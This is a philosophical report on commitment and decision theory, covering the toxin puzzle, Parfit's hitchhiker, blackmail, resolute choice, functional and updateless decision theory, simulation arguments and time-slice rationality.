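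A promise to oneself is weaker than a promise to someone else, because the only person who can enforce it is the one who wants to be released from it. Kavka makes an exception for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that an ordinary intention amounts to a promise to oneself that one is obliged to keep.

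Reputation gives the later self a reason to act if other people will hear what she did. Suppose the traveller may be stranded again, that a second rescue would be worth $1,000,000 to her after subtracting what she pays for it, and that no one will pick her up if she cheats the first driver. Paying him $1,000 is worthwhile if her chance of a second rescue, given that she pays, is above 0.1%. If some drivers would rescue her anyway, the difference between her chances if she pays and if she doesn't must be above 0.1%. A follower of CDT counts only the difference that her payment causes. A follower of EDT might pay even if no one will hear of it, because paying today is evidence that she will pay next time, and the next driver will be able to tell whether she will.

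Reputation is much less help against blackmail. Refusing costs the victim $999,000 more than paying, so to be worthwhile it must prevent more than 999 later demands of $1,000. At one demand a month, that would take over 83 years. An organisation that receives thousands of demands could more easily justify a refusal. But even a long series may not help if everyone knows which demand will be the last. The victim will pay the last demand, so refusing the second-to-last cannot prevent it, and by backward induction she pays them all.

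### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's puzzle removes these aids and leaves only the intention. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if a brain scanner detects, at midnight tonight, that she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She does not have to drink it to get the money, and she is free to change her mind once she has been paid.

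She first plans to intend to drink the toxin and then change her mind after midnight, but someone with that plan does not intend to drink it. Her son suggests arranging a penalty for not drinking, but her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract rules out penalties, hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. She then hopes that past winners had drunk the toxin, but her nephew finds no evidence of this. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink it.

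Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The woman has a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and she knows she will have none tomorrow. She cannot intend something just because the intention would be useful, just as she cannot believe something just because the belief would be useful. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention simply by making a decision.

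The scanner detects an intention, whereas the driver in the desert forecasts an act. If the woman sincerely intended to drink the toxin and then unexpectedly changed her mind, she would keep the million. A good enough driver would have foreseen the traveller's change of mind and left her behind. But the same obstacle stops the woman and the traveller at the start, because each knows that she will have no reason to act when the time comes.

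The detector could be much less accurate than Kavka's. Wapner (2024) substitutes a lie detector and reports current accuracy estimates of 70% to 80%. With a detector that is right 75% of the time, a woman who intends to drink and says so wins $750,000 on average, and one who only pretends wins $250,000. If people who form the intention always drink, forming it is the better policy as long as a day's illness is less bad than losing $500,000. But once the money is in her account, these averages give her no reason to drink.

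### Resolute choice

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, the best-known dissenters, think it can be rational to drink the toxin. In their view, a rational person can be a resolute chooser, so she can win the million by sincerely intending to drink it.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better harvesting both crops together than working alone. The farmer with the later crop will help first only if she expects help in return. But her neighbour is retiring to Florida after the harvest, doesn't care about her and has no reputation to protect. If he always does what will be best for him from then on, he will not return her help. She knows this, so they both work alone.

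Parfit would tell the retiring farmer to make himself irrational if he can. Gauthier rejects this advice because he thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to return help can sincerely offer to do so, and this gets his own crops in. Gauthier concludes that returning the help is rational, even though by then it only makes the farmer worse off.

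Gauthier thinks a person should keep a commitment if, when the time comes, keeping it will leave her better off than if she had made none. If she offered $100 for something whose owner would have taken $50, she should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to her. But if she promised to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that she needed the time to prepare for an important interview, she may break her word. By this test, the woman should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, and the traveller should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert.

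The blackmail victim fails this test. Her intention to refuse resembles a threat, since it succeeds only if she never has to carry it out. If a letter arrives anyway, refusing costs her $1,000,000, whereas she would have lost $1,000 if she had never formed the intention. She should therefore pay, and because she can work this out in advance, she cannot sincerely intend to refuse. Gauthier had previously defended carrying out deterrent threats, and he admits that this result is embarrassing. His resolute chooser pays both the driver and the blackmailer, while a follower of FDT pays only the driver.

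Gauthier does allow for general policies. If the victim has adopted a policy of refusing all blackmail, she should compare her position with what it would have been without the policy. On the figures above, she should refuse if the policy prevents more than 999 other demands. The threshold was the same when she refused for the sake of her reputation, but Gauthier also counts demands that the policy has already prevented, so the victim might have to refuse even the last demand she will ever receive.

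Parfit's desert island case shows how hard this is to accept. Parfit now supposes that the man would have died long ago if he hadn't learned to ignore threats, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut, but he will be blown up if he refuses. On one version of Gauthier's view, he should refuse, because acquiring the disposition to ignore threats has made his life go better overall. Parfit grants that talk of commitment has some appeal when a person has gained from being trustworthy, but thinks it makes little sense here.

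Gauthier's test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose harvesting together has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the retiring farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while working alone is worth 5. Joint harvesting is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his help unconditionally. But if he is unlucky, he will wish he had not promised, and by Gauthier's test he should not then help. His neighbour would therefore have an 80% chance of getting 10 and a 20% chance of getting 0, an average of 8. She can get 9 without him, so she works alone. Gauthier accepts that no way of reasoning can make a person's life go best as judged from every point in time.

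McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), appeals to what the selves can gain by cooperating. When Ann's tastes change overnight, Friday's Ann gets 10 if she is resolute and 6 if she is sophisticated, without needing ropes or contracts. Bratman quotes McClennen's aim of finding "a fair bargain" between a person's selves at different times, but objects that the earlier self will be gone when the later one acts, so she cannot respond if the later self breaks the bargain. For example, the city self has already received everything the desert self had to offer.

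In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) criticises the use of such arguments to defend resisting temptation. Thoma argues that they fail if a person's acts are judged by her preferences. If the standard is instead some more basic desire, a passing preference can misrepresent that desire, and she then has a straightforward reason to resist temptation without any bargain between selves. This may help Ann, whose wish for a day off on Saturday might not reflect what she really cares about. It doesn't help to show that the city self should pay, because the city self is not mistaken in preferring to keep $1,000.

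### Plans and second thoughts

Bratman has a more modest account of how a plan affects later choices. People have limited time and knowledge, so they settle some questions in advance. A plan then guides what they think about next, since they have to find means to carry it out and rule out options that don't fit. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman holds that a person who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

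This matters most when the later self has no clear preference. Bratman uses Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French, and who thinks the values on each side cannot be compared. If he decides to stay and then switches, each choice may express something he values, but he governs his life over time less well than if he had kept to his decision. The city self, by contrast, can easily compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing, so the earlier plan has no open question to settle.

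Bratman also proposes a condition about regret. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise it as saying that a person should stick to a resolution if she would be glad at the end that she had, and would regret it if she had not. Ann may well be glad on Monday that she worked on Saturday. But the woman with the million dollars will not regret leaving the toxin undrunk, and a self-interested traveller will not regret keeping her $1,000. The condition therefore supports resisting temptation but not paying the driver. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the toxin.

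Bratman holds that a rational planner must suppose that carrying out her plan will be rationally permissible when the time comes. If it would be irrational for the city self to pay, the desert self cannot rationally plan to pay. So the traveller cannot use the plan itself to make payment rational.

An intention is supposed to make it rational for the later self to follow through even if she would abandon it on reconsidering. Hinchman (2015), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why the later self's own view should not decide what is rational for her to do. Hinchman answers that a person who forms an intention expects the story she tells about herself to carry her later self through to the act. This may happen to a traveller who sees herself as someone who settles her debts. But the answer does not help with a traveller who stops outside the bank to reconsider.

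### Why not just pay?

Carlsmith asks why he should bother with a bomb when he could simply pay in the city. Gauthier anticipated this question. He imagines someone who spends the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth that will deliver the toxin at eight in the morning. He argues that if the million is worth a miserable night as well as a day's illness, it must be rational to decide to drink the toxin and skip the night on the couch.

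In the desert, the traveller compares two plans. If the bomb costs $5,000 to set up, she spends $6,000 with it and $1,000 without it. The cheaper plan is better, but she can choose it only if she can get her later self to pay without the bomb.

DiGiovanni answers that intending to do something does not bind the later self who will have to do it, since she has new information and her own decision to make. Whether paying is rational is in dispute, so the traveller would beg the question if she replied that her later self will pay because she will see that it is rational. DiGiovanni accepts that intentions usually work, either because nothing relevant changes before the act or because the intention already determines what the person will do, leaving her nothing to decide. If the traveller can bind herself by an effort of mind, time-slice rationality already tells her to do so. But DiGiovanni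 worries that people overrate this ability and may give up money to honour "fake commitments", which never benefited them because they could always have decided otherwise.

He is right that the desert self cannot choose the city self's act for her. But resolutions can bind more or less strongly, and even a weak one can be worth making. Suppose a resolution has only a 10% chance of holding and the driver can judge, as accurately as before, whether it will. Forming it is then worth a tenth of $979,010, or about $97,900. If a resolution to refuse blackmail is equally likely to hold, it is worth $100 when the blackmailer never makes a mistake, and $10 when he threatens 0.09% of refusers. A person who practises keeping her resolutions therefore gains something valuable, especially if she often needs other people to trust her.

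### Functional decision theory as a theory of commitment

This suggests reading FDT as a theory of what to commit oneself to, and letting another theory decide which acts are rational. On this reading, a person resolves now to do whatever it would have been best to commit herself to before each problem arose. A follower of CDT can approve of the resolution, because it will affect how future predictors treat her. If the resolution holds, she later pays the driver, and she refuses to pay the blackmailer if he predicts her accurately enough.

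This reading makes FDT's strangest advice easier to understand. A victim who refuses after receiving the letter need not believe that refusing will now benefit her. She can see herself as honouring a commitment that was worth making but turned out badly. Parfit could accept this description and still call her refusal irrational.

But FDT and the resolution sometimes recommend different acts. In retro-blackmail, the researcher bases his forecast on the agent's old code, so an agent that follows CDT has no reason to make its resolution cover that forecast, whereas an agent that follows FDT refuses. Few people have been studied so closely before making a resolution, so the difference may rarely matter in practice.

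DiGiovanni agrees that it might be reasonable, ex ante, for a person to convince herself that updateless choice is rational. He objects to extending this justification to cases in which no earlier self existed to benefit. For example, some people appeal to updateless choice in puzzles about what a person can infer from her own existence, even though she did not exist beforehand to want a commitment.

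## Whether a later self has reason to comply without being bound

The traveller may reach town without having set up a penalty, made a resolution or come to care about repaying drivers. People who think she still has reason to pay rely on at least one of three assumptions.

There are three possible reasons for the hitchhiker to pay the driver once she is in town. The first is that her act and the driver's forecast both depend on the procedure she is now using to decide, so she should suppose that they change together. The second is that she should not update on what she has seen, so she should choose as if she did not yet know she was in town. The third is that she cares about selves in other branches, meaning other ways events could have gone, such as the one in which the driver left her behind.

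Assuming a shared procedure is not enough to make the traveller pay, because she can see that she is in town whatever the procedure's output. Ignoring what she has seen is not enough either. The blindfolded follower of CDT did not know where she was, but she kept still because she thought that nodding could not affect the driver's decision. The traveller pays if she both assumes a shared procedure and ignores what she has seen, since she then compares an expected −$10,990 for paying with −$990,000 for refusing.

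| Way of choosing | Does the forecast vary with her choice? | Does she use the fact that she is in town? | Does she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | Yes | No |
| CDT without updating | No | No | No |
| FDT with full updating | Yes, through a shared procedure | Yes | No |
| FDT | Yes, through a shared procedure | No | Yes |
| Policy-based CDT | Yes, through an earlier physical cause | No | Yes |

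Updateless choice means following the policy that was best before one's observations. It is not a complete theory, because it doesn't specify what depends on the policy. One version, updateless decision theory, includes the same logical connections as FDT. Barnett proposes another, *policy-based CDT*, which allows only causal connections, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis written with AI systems in mind. None of these theories requires the traveller to care about selves in other branches.

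### Functional decision theory, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares call the connection between an act and an accurate forecast of it *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her writing depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if the calculator is pink and another in Tokyo happens to be pink too, their colours are only correlated, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

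Their best argument for taking this dependence seriously is a case called Death in Damascus. Death tells a man that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book lists the city where the man will be, based on a perfect forecast. The man can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 on fleeing to Aleppo, and surviving is worth $1,000,000 to him. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) treats the entry in the book as fixed, so he wants to flee whenever he expects to stay, and to stay whenever he expects to flee. Suppose somebody offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If he lets the coin decide, he has a 50% chance of surviving. He turns it down because he calculates that he already has at least a 50% chance of choosing the city that Death is not in, even though he also believes that Death will find him wherever he decides to go.

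This is a serious problem for causal decision theory, but the man has not yet seen where Death will be. The traveller has already seen the result of the driver's forecast, so she needs a further reason to ignore it.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows how FDT handles such an observation. The agent sees two full boxes, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Her decision procedure has one output for seeing both boxes full and another for seeing the second box empty. Since she sees both full, she considers only what the procedure should output in that case.

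She first supposes that her output for full boxes is "leave the $1,000". The predictor has probably foreseen this, so the second box is probably full. If the predictor was wrong and the box is empty, her output for an empty box applies and she takes the $1,000. She then supposes that her output for full boxes is "take both", in which case she probably finds the second box empty. The expected totals are $990,010 and $11,000, the same as for the two policies, so she leaves the $1,000.

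When a follower of FDT supposes that she takes both boxes, she imagines that she is probably looking at an empty box, although she can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this case includes the observation of a full box, but their calculation leaves it out. Including it would give totals of $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so she would take both. She therefore uses what she sees only to decide which of her outputs to consider.

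The agent also has to suppose that her procedure gave a different output for full boxes, which is impossible. Barnett objects that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could prove that taking both boxes would bring her any sum.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even when supposing it false probably leads to a contradiction. The agent also has an easier task, since she only has to work out how the predictor's forecast would change. This is a good answer while she is deliberating, because, like the mathematician, she does not yet know the truth. It is less helpful for working out what the other option would have been worth once she knows what her procedure outputs.

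She could avoid the contradiction by supposing that she used a different procedure, but then the forecast might be wrong, because the predictor studied the procedure she actually has. To keep the forecast accurate, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual procedure as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

### Does the traveller still pay if she updates?

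A version of FDT that fits time-slice rationality would keep the shared procedure but let the agent update fully on what she has seen. She would still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem and cooperate with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because she has seen nothing that settles what the predictor or the twin did.

It does make a difference in town. She has already arrived, whether her procedure outputs "pay" or "refuse", so paying is worth −$1,000, refusing is worth $0, and she keeps the money. A blackmail victim who has read the letter likewise knows that the program is running, so she pays. In both cases, a follower of this version does the same as a follower of CDT.

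Someone could try to justify paying by having the traveller use her arrival only as evidence about whether the driver made a mistake, and then ask what would have happened if her procedure had given the other output. If she was almost certain that she would pay, her arrival suggests that the driver's forecast was right. An accurate driver would have left her to die if her procedure had output "refuse", so she pays. But if she was almost certain that she would refuse, her arrival suggests that the driver was wrong. A driver who made the same mistake would have left her behind if her procedure had output "pay", so she refuses.

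Each expectation is therefore self-confirming, and the calculation gives her no reason to hold one rather than another. It also compares what would have happened to her in the desert, whereas her choice in town determines whether she keeps her $1,000. A self who updates in the ordinary way on having arrived has no reason to pay.

### Choosing the policy that caused the forecast

Barnett tries to keep the advantages of FDT without supposing anything impossible. In policy-based CDT, an agent's policy is a physical state, such as an arrangement of neurons or a piece of source code, that causes both her act and the forecast. She intervenes on this state, so that the value of an act *a* is

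V(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | do(policy prescribes *a*)) × U(*o*),

where *o* ranges over the possible outcomes and "do" marks an intervention. In Newcomb's problem, a policy of taking one box causes the predictor to fill the second box, so she takes one. In the smoking lesion problem, her policy has no effect on the lesion, so she smokes.

The theory's verdicts depend on where the policy is located. Barnett places it in the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's procedure. Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that follows it. The writing on the whiteboard caused both agents' behaviour, so each agent cooperates with its twin. If the professor had only told the students to use their favourite decision theory and they had independently chosen the same one, neither agent's policy would have caused the other's,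 and both would defect. An FDT agent would cooperate in both cases, because the two agents compute the same function.

Barnett disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein, who argued that an agent that chose its policy by the policy's causal effects would pay when retro-blackmailed. Barnett replies that the agent's original code is the policy, and that this code caused both the researcher's forecast and the agent's later behaviour. An agent following policy-based CDT therefore rewrites itself to refuse.

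No present self can change her original code. Barnett argues that anyone who can freely choose her acts can also choose her policy, because a policy is a collection of acts for different problems. This may give the traveller control over her policy from now on. But the driver responded to the traveller's state when they met in the desert, and nothing the traveller does in town will cause that state to have been different. In the model of temporal selves, at most an earlier self could intervene on it. Policy-based CDT avoids FDT's logical impossibility, but does so by giving the traveller control over her own past.

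Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more direct argument for paying. If it is rational to precommit to an act, they claim, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. In Barnett's counterexample, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to a woman. She gets $100 off if she preregistered last year, so it would have been worth preregistering and then joining. But she cannot remember whether she preregistered. If she thinks the probability that she did is *p*, her expected gain from joining is 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 50 dollars, and she should join only if *p* is more than one half. If she had not preregistered, behaving as though she had would lose her $50.

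The gym gives its discount for filling in a form, whereas the driver acts on a prediction of whether the traveller will pay. The principle could therefore be limited to cases in which somebody predicts the act itself. But what to do in those cases is the question in dispute, so the limited principle cannot show that the traveller should pay.

### How much she would have to ignore

Policy-based CDT's answer depends on whether the agent uses what she has learned since she formed her policy. Barnett illustrates this with another version of the earlier coin toss, in which a psychologist asks for $5 on tails and gives $1,000,000 on heads to anyone he predicts would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying loses the agent $5 if she uses this fact, but if she ignores it, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50.

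Barnett thinks the later self should ignore what she has observed and pay, but admits to having no compelling argument about this case. Barnett argues instead from the hitchhiker case, where a traveller who will ignore her arrival when deciding whether to pay can credibly assure the driver that she will. This shows that the habit of ignoring such observations is useful, which defenders of the two-self model already accept.

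An updateless agent must also decide how much of her evidence to ignore. Christopher Meacham proposes that she use the beliefs she ought to have had before she had any evidence. Barnett objects that this discards things she needs to know about her situation, and proposes that she ignore only what she has observed since forming her policy. If the traveller ignored everything she had learned, she would no longer know that the driver could tell whether she would pay, which is the reason for having the policy. But if she ignores only some of her evidence, she needs a reason to ignore the fact that she is in town and not, for example, the fact that the driver has already gone home.

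An updateless agent is not always easy to exploit. Suppose the psychologist secretly keeps tossing the coin until it lands tails and then asks for $5. Barnett points out that this is a different problem, because no policy wins the $1,000,000. An updateless agent who knows about the repeated tosses refuses to pay.

### A coin toss for one person and for three

A woman agrees to a bet on a fair coin. She will win $2 on heads if and only if an almost perfect predictor expects that she would pay $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The coin lands tails. Paying now costs her $1 and gains her nothing, so followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) refuse, while an updateless agent pays.

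In another version of the case, three people divide the roles. Alice agrees to the toss. Bob will get $2 on heads if the predictor expects that Clare would pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, but each of them cares only about their own money. Alice wants Clare to have a policy of paying, because it is worth an expected $0.50 to Bob and Clare together. Bob wants this too. But if the coin lands tails, paying would cost Clare $1, and few people would call her irrational for refusing.

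Alice corresponds to the woman before the toss, Bob to the woman after heads and Clare to the woman after tails. The sums of money are the same. Anyone who thinks that the woman should pay but Clare need not must therefore find a connection between the woman's selves that Clare and Bob lack. An obvious candidate is that the woman's selves care about each other.

Ordinary concern is not enough, however. Suppose Clare values a dollar for Bob as much as a dollar for herself. The coin has landed tails, so Bob gets nothing whether she pays or not, and she still has no reason to pay. She would have to care about how Bob would have done on heads, and give this the weight it had before the toss. If a dollar for him in that branch is worth *w* dollars to her, and she supposes that the forecast varies with her choice, paying is worth

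½ × 2*w* − ½ × 1 = *w* − ½.

She pays if *w* is more than one half. If *w* is 1, her calculation is the same as Alice's.

Caring about other branches can therefore replace the assumption that she doesn't update. The weight of an outcome in her decision is its probability multiplied by how much she cares about it. She can keep the heads branch in her calculation by leaving its probability at one half, or by accepting that it did not happen and continuing to care about it as much as before. Neither makes the forecast depend on her choice, so she still needs the shared procedure or something like it.

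This kind of concern is easier to understand if the other branch is real. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a suitable coin toss leads to both outcomes, so Bob would be a real person who gets $2. If only one outcome happens, Clare gives up a dollar and nobody ever benefits. Most people who save for their old age would not pay to make it true that they would have been richer if a coin had landed differently.

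Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, also argues that decisions can depend on how much identical copies care about each other. In one of his cases, a fair coin determines whether a machine creates one copy of a woman or two, in identical rooms. Suppose heads produces one copy and tails two, and each copy can buy a ticket for *x* dollars that pays $1 on tails. All the copies will decide alike. If they care about their total wealth, buying is worth −½*x* + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*, so they will pay up to about 67 cents. If they care about their average wealth, buying is worth −½*x* + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, so they will pay only up to 50 cents. Their evidence and reasoning are the same either way.

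Armstrong adds that identical selfish copies want different things, because each may think "everything to me" but mean a different person by "me". He assumes that an agent can commit her future self to a decision unless that self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. By this principle, the woman who sees tails must pay if she still cares about the heads branch, but need not if she now cares only about the self who saw tails. The principle therefore cannot determine whether she should still care about the heads branch.

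The woman's later self can have reason to refuse even when the loss does not always fall on the self after tails. Suppose the predictor asks her for $1 whichever way the coin lands, and also gives her $2 if he expects that she would have paid had it landed the other way. If she would always pay, she gains $1 for certain, and if she would always refuse, she gets nothing. Every self would therefore be better off if they all paid. Yet each self still gains $1 by refusing, because her $2 depends on what she would have done on the other side. As in the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that mutual cooperation is better does not give a self who updates and cares only about her own branch a reason to cooperate.

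### Whether the self in town might be a simulation

The traveller can also have reason to pay even if she updates on everything she sees. If the driver makes his forecast by simulating her arrival in town, the simulated traveller also sees the town, so seeing it does not assure the traveller that she has already been rescued. She may be the simulation, in which case her choice will cause the driver to pick up the real traveller or leave her to die.

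Neal made this argument about Newcomb's problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends a similar view in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He points out that a person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters, and concludes that a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to amount to another copy of her. This is plausible for a predictor who can forecast anybody's choice, however they make it, but a driver who is right about most ordinary people might only need to notice whether they blush.

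Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that if a follower of CDT thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more to her than taking both. In a second case, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate her and fills the box at random if he does not, so he is right 75% of the time. Her probability of being the simulation is then ¼ if she assigns each result of the coin toss a probability of one half, or ⅓ if she counts every expected copy of herself equally. Either probability is high enough for her to take one box.

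Cooper and colleagues extend this method to cases in which nobody runs a simulation. In one example, Dorothea thinks her twin's behaviour depends on her own in a complicated way. She can represent the twin as running three simulations of her for each choice and usually copying the majority. The twin chooses twice, which makes six simulations, so Dorothea gives herself a probability of only 1/7 of being the real Dorothea. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a follower of CDT can stick to the policy that is best ex ante, though there may be other policies she can stick to as well. The method fails for some cases in which a tiny change in the decision-maker's policy would cause a sudden jump in other people's behaviour. It is also hard to see why Dorothea should believe that she is probably a simulation when she knows that her twin is a person who isn't running any.

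The following calculation is this report's own and applies the argument to the hitchhiker and the blackmail victim. Suppose that the driver and the blackmailer each predict perfectly by running one simulation, that nobody can tell whether she herself is simulated, and that the simulated self cares only about what happens to the real person. A follower of CDT holds the other instance's act fixed while she chooses her own. If a real self and a simulated self both face the choice, she thinks she is equally likely to be either.

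| Who is choosing | What the other instance does | Gain from paying if simulated | Gain from paying if real | Chance of being simulated at which she pays | Her actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller in town | Pays | $999,000 | −$1,000 | Above 0.1% | 50% |
| Traveller in town | Refuses | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Above 0.1% | 100% |
| Victim with the letter | Pays | −$1,000 | $999,000 | Below 99.9% | 50% |
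| Victim with the letter | Refuses | −$1,000,000 | $999,000 | Below 49.97% | 100% |

If the traveller is disposed to pay, she thinks she has a 50% chance of being simulated, far above the 0.1% needed to make paying worthwhile, so she pays. If she is disposed to refuse, the real traveller never reaches town, so anyone who sees the town must be the simulation, and she saves the real traveller's life by paying. Paying is therefore the only pure (non-randomised) choice that is stable, meaning that she still prefers it when she expects the other instance to make it.

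As in the earlier case of a simulated reader, paying and refusing are both stable for the victim, so she cannot use the calculation to choose between these dispositions. If readers of the letter randomise, she does better by paying if they pay more than about 50.05% of the time, and by refusing if they pay less often.

The traveller's result does not depend on the driver predicting perfectly. Suppose he simulates her 98% of the time and otherwise decides at random, which makes him right 99% of the time. If she counts expected copies equally, the chance that she is the simulated copy is about 50% if she is disposed to pay and 99% if she is disposed to refuse. She pays in both cases. A traveller who is disposed to pay will still do so as long as the chance that the driver uses a simulation at all is above about 0.1%.

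She does need to believe that the driver might have such an ability, however. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. Neal argues that moderately accurate predictors could exist now by using statistical patterns in how people choose, and that it is rational to take both boxes when facing one. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If a simulated mind would be conscious, as functionalists believe, the participant cannot tell whether she is real or simulated, and both CDT and EDT recommend taking one box. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several of them, Neal finds that she may do best by choosing at random.

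By the same reasoning, a traveller whose driver only reads her face or voice should keep her money once she is in town. The simulation argument gives her a reason to pay only if the driver can simulate her decision, which would make the driver far more unusual than the one in the story.

The driver would be hard to keep reliable if travellers could tell whether they were simulated. A simulated traveller who recognised a flaw in her surroundings might pay there and refuse in the real town, so the driver would be wrong about her. A real traveller might also find something the driver could not have simulated, such as the correct answer to a question he could not have solved. She would then know she was real and keep her money.

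The simulated traveller must also care about the real one, or saving the real one gives her no reason to pay. With a 50% chance of being simulated, she pays even if the real traveller's welfare matters to her only about 0.1% as much as her own would. This requirement is less demanding than asking Clare to care about Bob in a branch that did not happen, because the real traveller exists and will live or die depending on what the simulated one does.

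Holding the other instance's act fixed affects what the victim does but not what the traveller does. If the blackmailer's simulations are perfect, no real victim refuses. For a victim who follows EDT, refusing is therefore conclusive evidence that she is the simulation and that no real letter will arrive, so refusing is worth $0. Paying is evidence that the real victim will pay too, so it is worth −$1,000, and she refuses. A traveller in town who follows EDT pays, because refusing would be conclusive evidence that the real traveller will die in the desert. With perfect simulations and concern for the real person, a follower of EDT can carry out the best plan in both cases, even after updating on everything she sees.

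## Whether rationality belongs to each self or to the whole person

Suppose the traveller in town knows she is not a simulation, takes account of everything she has seen and cares only about her own branch, so she keeps her money. A critic could still call her irrational, on the grounds that she is one person and people who choose as she does usually die in the desert. If time-slice rationality is true, the critic is wrong, because the desert self and the city self each did the best she could.

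### Two arguments for judging each self separately

Hedden argues from puzzle cases about personal identity. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans and vaporises her body and at the same moment creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has become Lefty, Righty, both or neither. Hedden points out that we can work out what Lefty ought to believe without settling this question. If Lefty steps out and sees rain, she should believe that it is raining, whether or not she is Pre.

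*Conditionalization*, the standard rule for changing one's beliefs, depends on personal identity. Under this rule, a person who learns *E* should believe *H* as strongly as she previously believed *H* on the supposition that *E* was true. Pre's beliefs therefore constrain Lefty's only if Lefty and Pre are the same person.

Hedden also argues from the idea that being rational means believing and acting sensibly given one's perspective on the world, which he takes to consist of one's present state of mind. He borrows a case in which guardians toss a coin to decide whether a visitor will reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she comes by sea, they will replace her memory of the voyage with a false memory of mountains as she enters. If she comes by the mountains, she is certain of her route while travelling, but once inside she should be only 50% sure, because she would have the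 same memory either way. Conditionalization would require her to stay certain, because it lets her change her mind only when she learns something relevant, and she has learned nothing new about her route. Hedden concludes that what she saw yesterday matters today only through its effect on her present state of mind.

Hedden replaces the rule with the claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one reasonable set of beliefs. People who always match their beliefs to their present evidence will then have fairly stable beliefs, even though no rule refers to their past. If they forget nothing, their beliefs will also change as conditionalization requires. The choices of Hedden's selves can therefore still match the best plan when the selves share a utility function and nobody acts on a forecast of those choices.

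If Hedden is right, the traveller's promise in the desert matters in town only through what she now remembers and cares about. His duplication example also raises a problem for the view that she must pay because she is the person the driver rescued. Suppose a teletransporter duplicates her on the way to the bank, and the two duplicates, Lefty and Righty, each step out with $1,000. It would be strange if Lefty had to work out whether she was the person the driver rescued before she could tell whether it was rational to pay.

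This is more awkward for Gauthier, who asks whether a person's own life goes better, than for followers of functional decision theory (FDT). Followers of FDT ask only whether the driver's forecast depended on the procedure Lefty is now using, so they don't need to know whether Lefty is Pre. They can therefore agree with Hedden that identity is irrelevant and still think Lefty should pay. But they cannot easily accept his claim about perspective, because Lefty's present perspective includes the fact that she is in town.

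### Whether a momentary self can reason

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any instant an arrow occupies a single position, so it does not move at any instant, and Zeno concluded that it never moves. Podgorski grants that what a person ought to believe at an instant depends only on her state of mind at that instant. But it does not follow that every standard of rationality applies to instants. A person can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over a stretch of time, and Podgorski thinks that people likewise reason well or badly only over a stretch of time.

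Podgorski gives the example of a friend, Minnie, who delights in breaking her promises but superstitiously keeps any she makes on the thirteenth of the month. On the thirteenth, she promises to come to his party. He begins to infer that she will come, but he forgets the date at the very moment he forms the belief. Without the date, his evidence suggests that she will stay away. Podgorski thinks it is still rational for him to form the belief, because he had good evidence for it while he was reasoning.

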